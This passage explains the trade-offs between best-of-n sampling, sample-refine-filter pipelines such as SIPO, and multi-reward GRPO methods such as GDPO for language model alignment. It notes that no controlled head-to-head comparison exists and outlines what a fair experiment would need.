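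Best-of-n uses KL divergence more efficiently than reinforcement learning, but that doesn't make a data-centric pipeline better. Best-of-n has to generate n responses for every answer it gives a user. Fine-tuning on the selected responses avoids this, but it can move the model much further than the selection did, as in the rejection sampling results. Best-of-n also becomes impractical for large changes, since a KL of 10 would take about 60,000 responses per prompt, while reinforcement learning can make changes that large.

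### The missing comparison

No published experiment compares a pipeline that samples, refines and filters responses, such as SIPO, with multi-reward GRPO, such as GDPO, using the same model, prompts, reward models and amount of compute. Developers would need this comparison most when choosing between the two approaches. Limited resources are one reason it is missing. *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation* (2025), which describes models trained with GRPO on four qualities including safety, reports that a full comparison with PPO or DPO was beyond the resources available.

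Comparing finished systems can't replace experiments under equal conditions. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter research agent entirely offline. On a Chinese web-search benchmark it scored 26.6, ahead of a 32-billion-parameter agent trained partly online (25.5) but behind another eight-billion-parameter one (31.8). These agents learned from different data, so their scores don't isolate the effect of online training. Even when individual teams report results before and after online reinforcement learning, the change on this benchmark varies from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 15.8.

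A fair test would train both families on prompts where helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, under several weightings, and have judges not used in training score the results. It would also need versions of the pipeline that refresh their data at different intervals, to separate the value of refining and filtering from the value of fresh data. One of GDPO's mathematics runs generates about as many responses as 50 rounds of RCS sampling, and a pipeline with 50 rounds is already semi-online.
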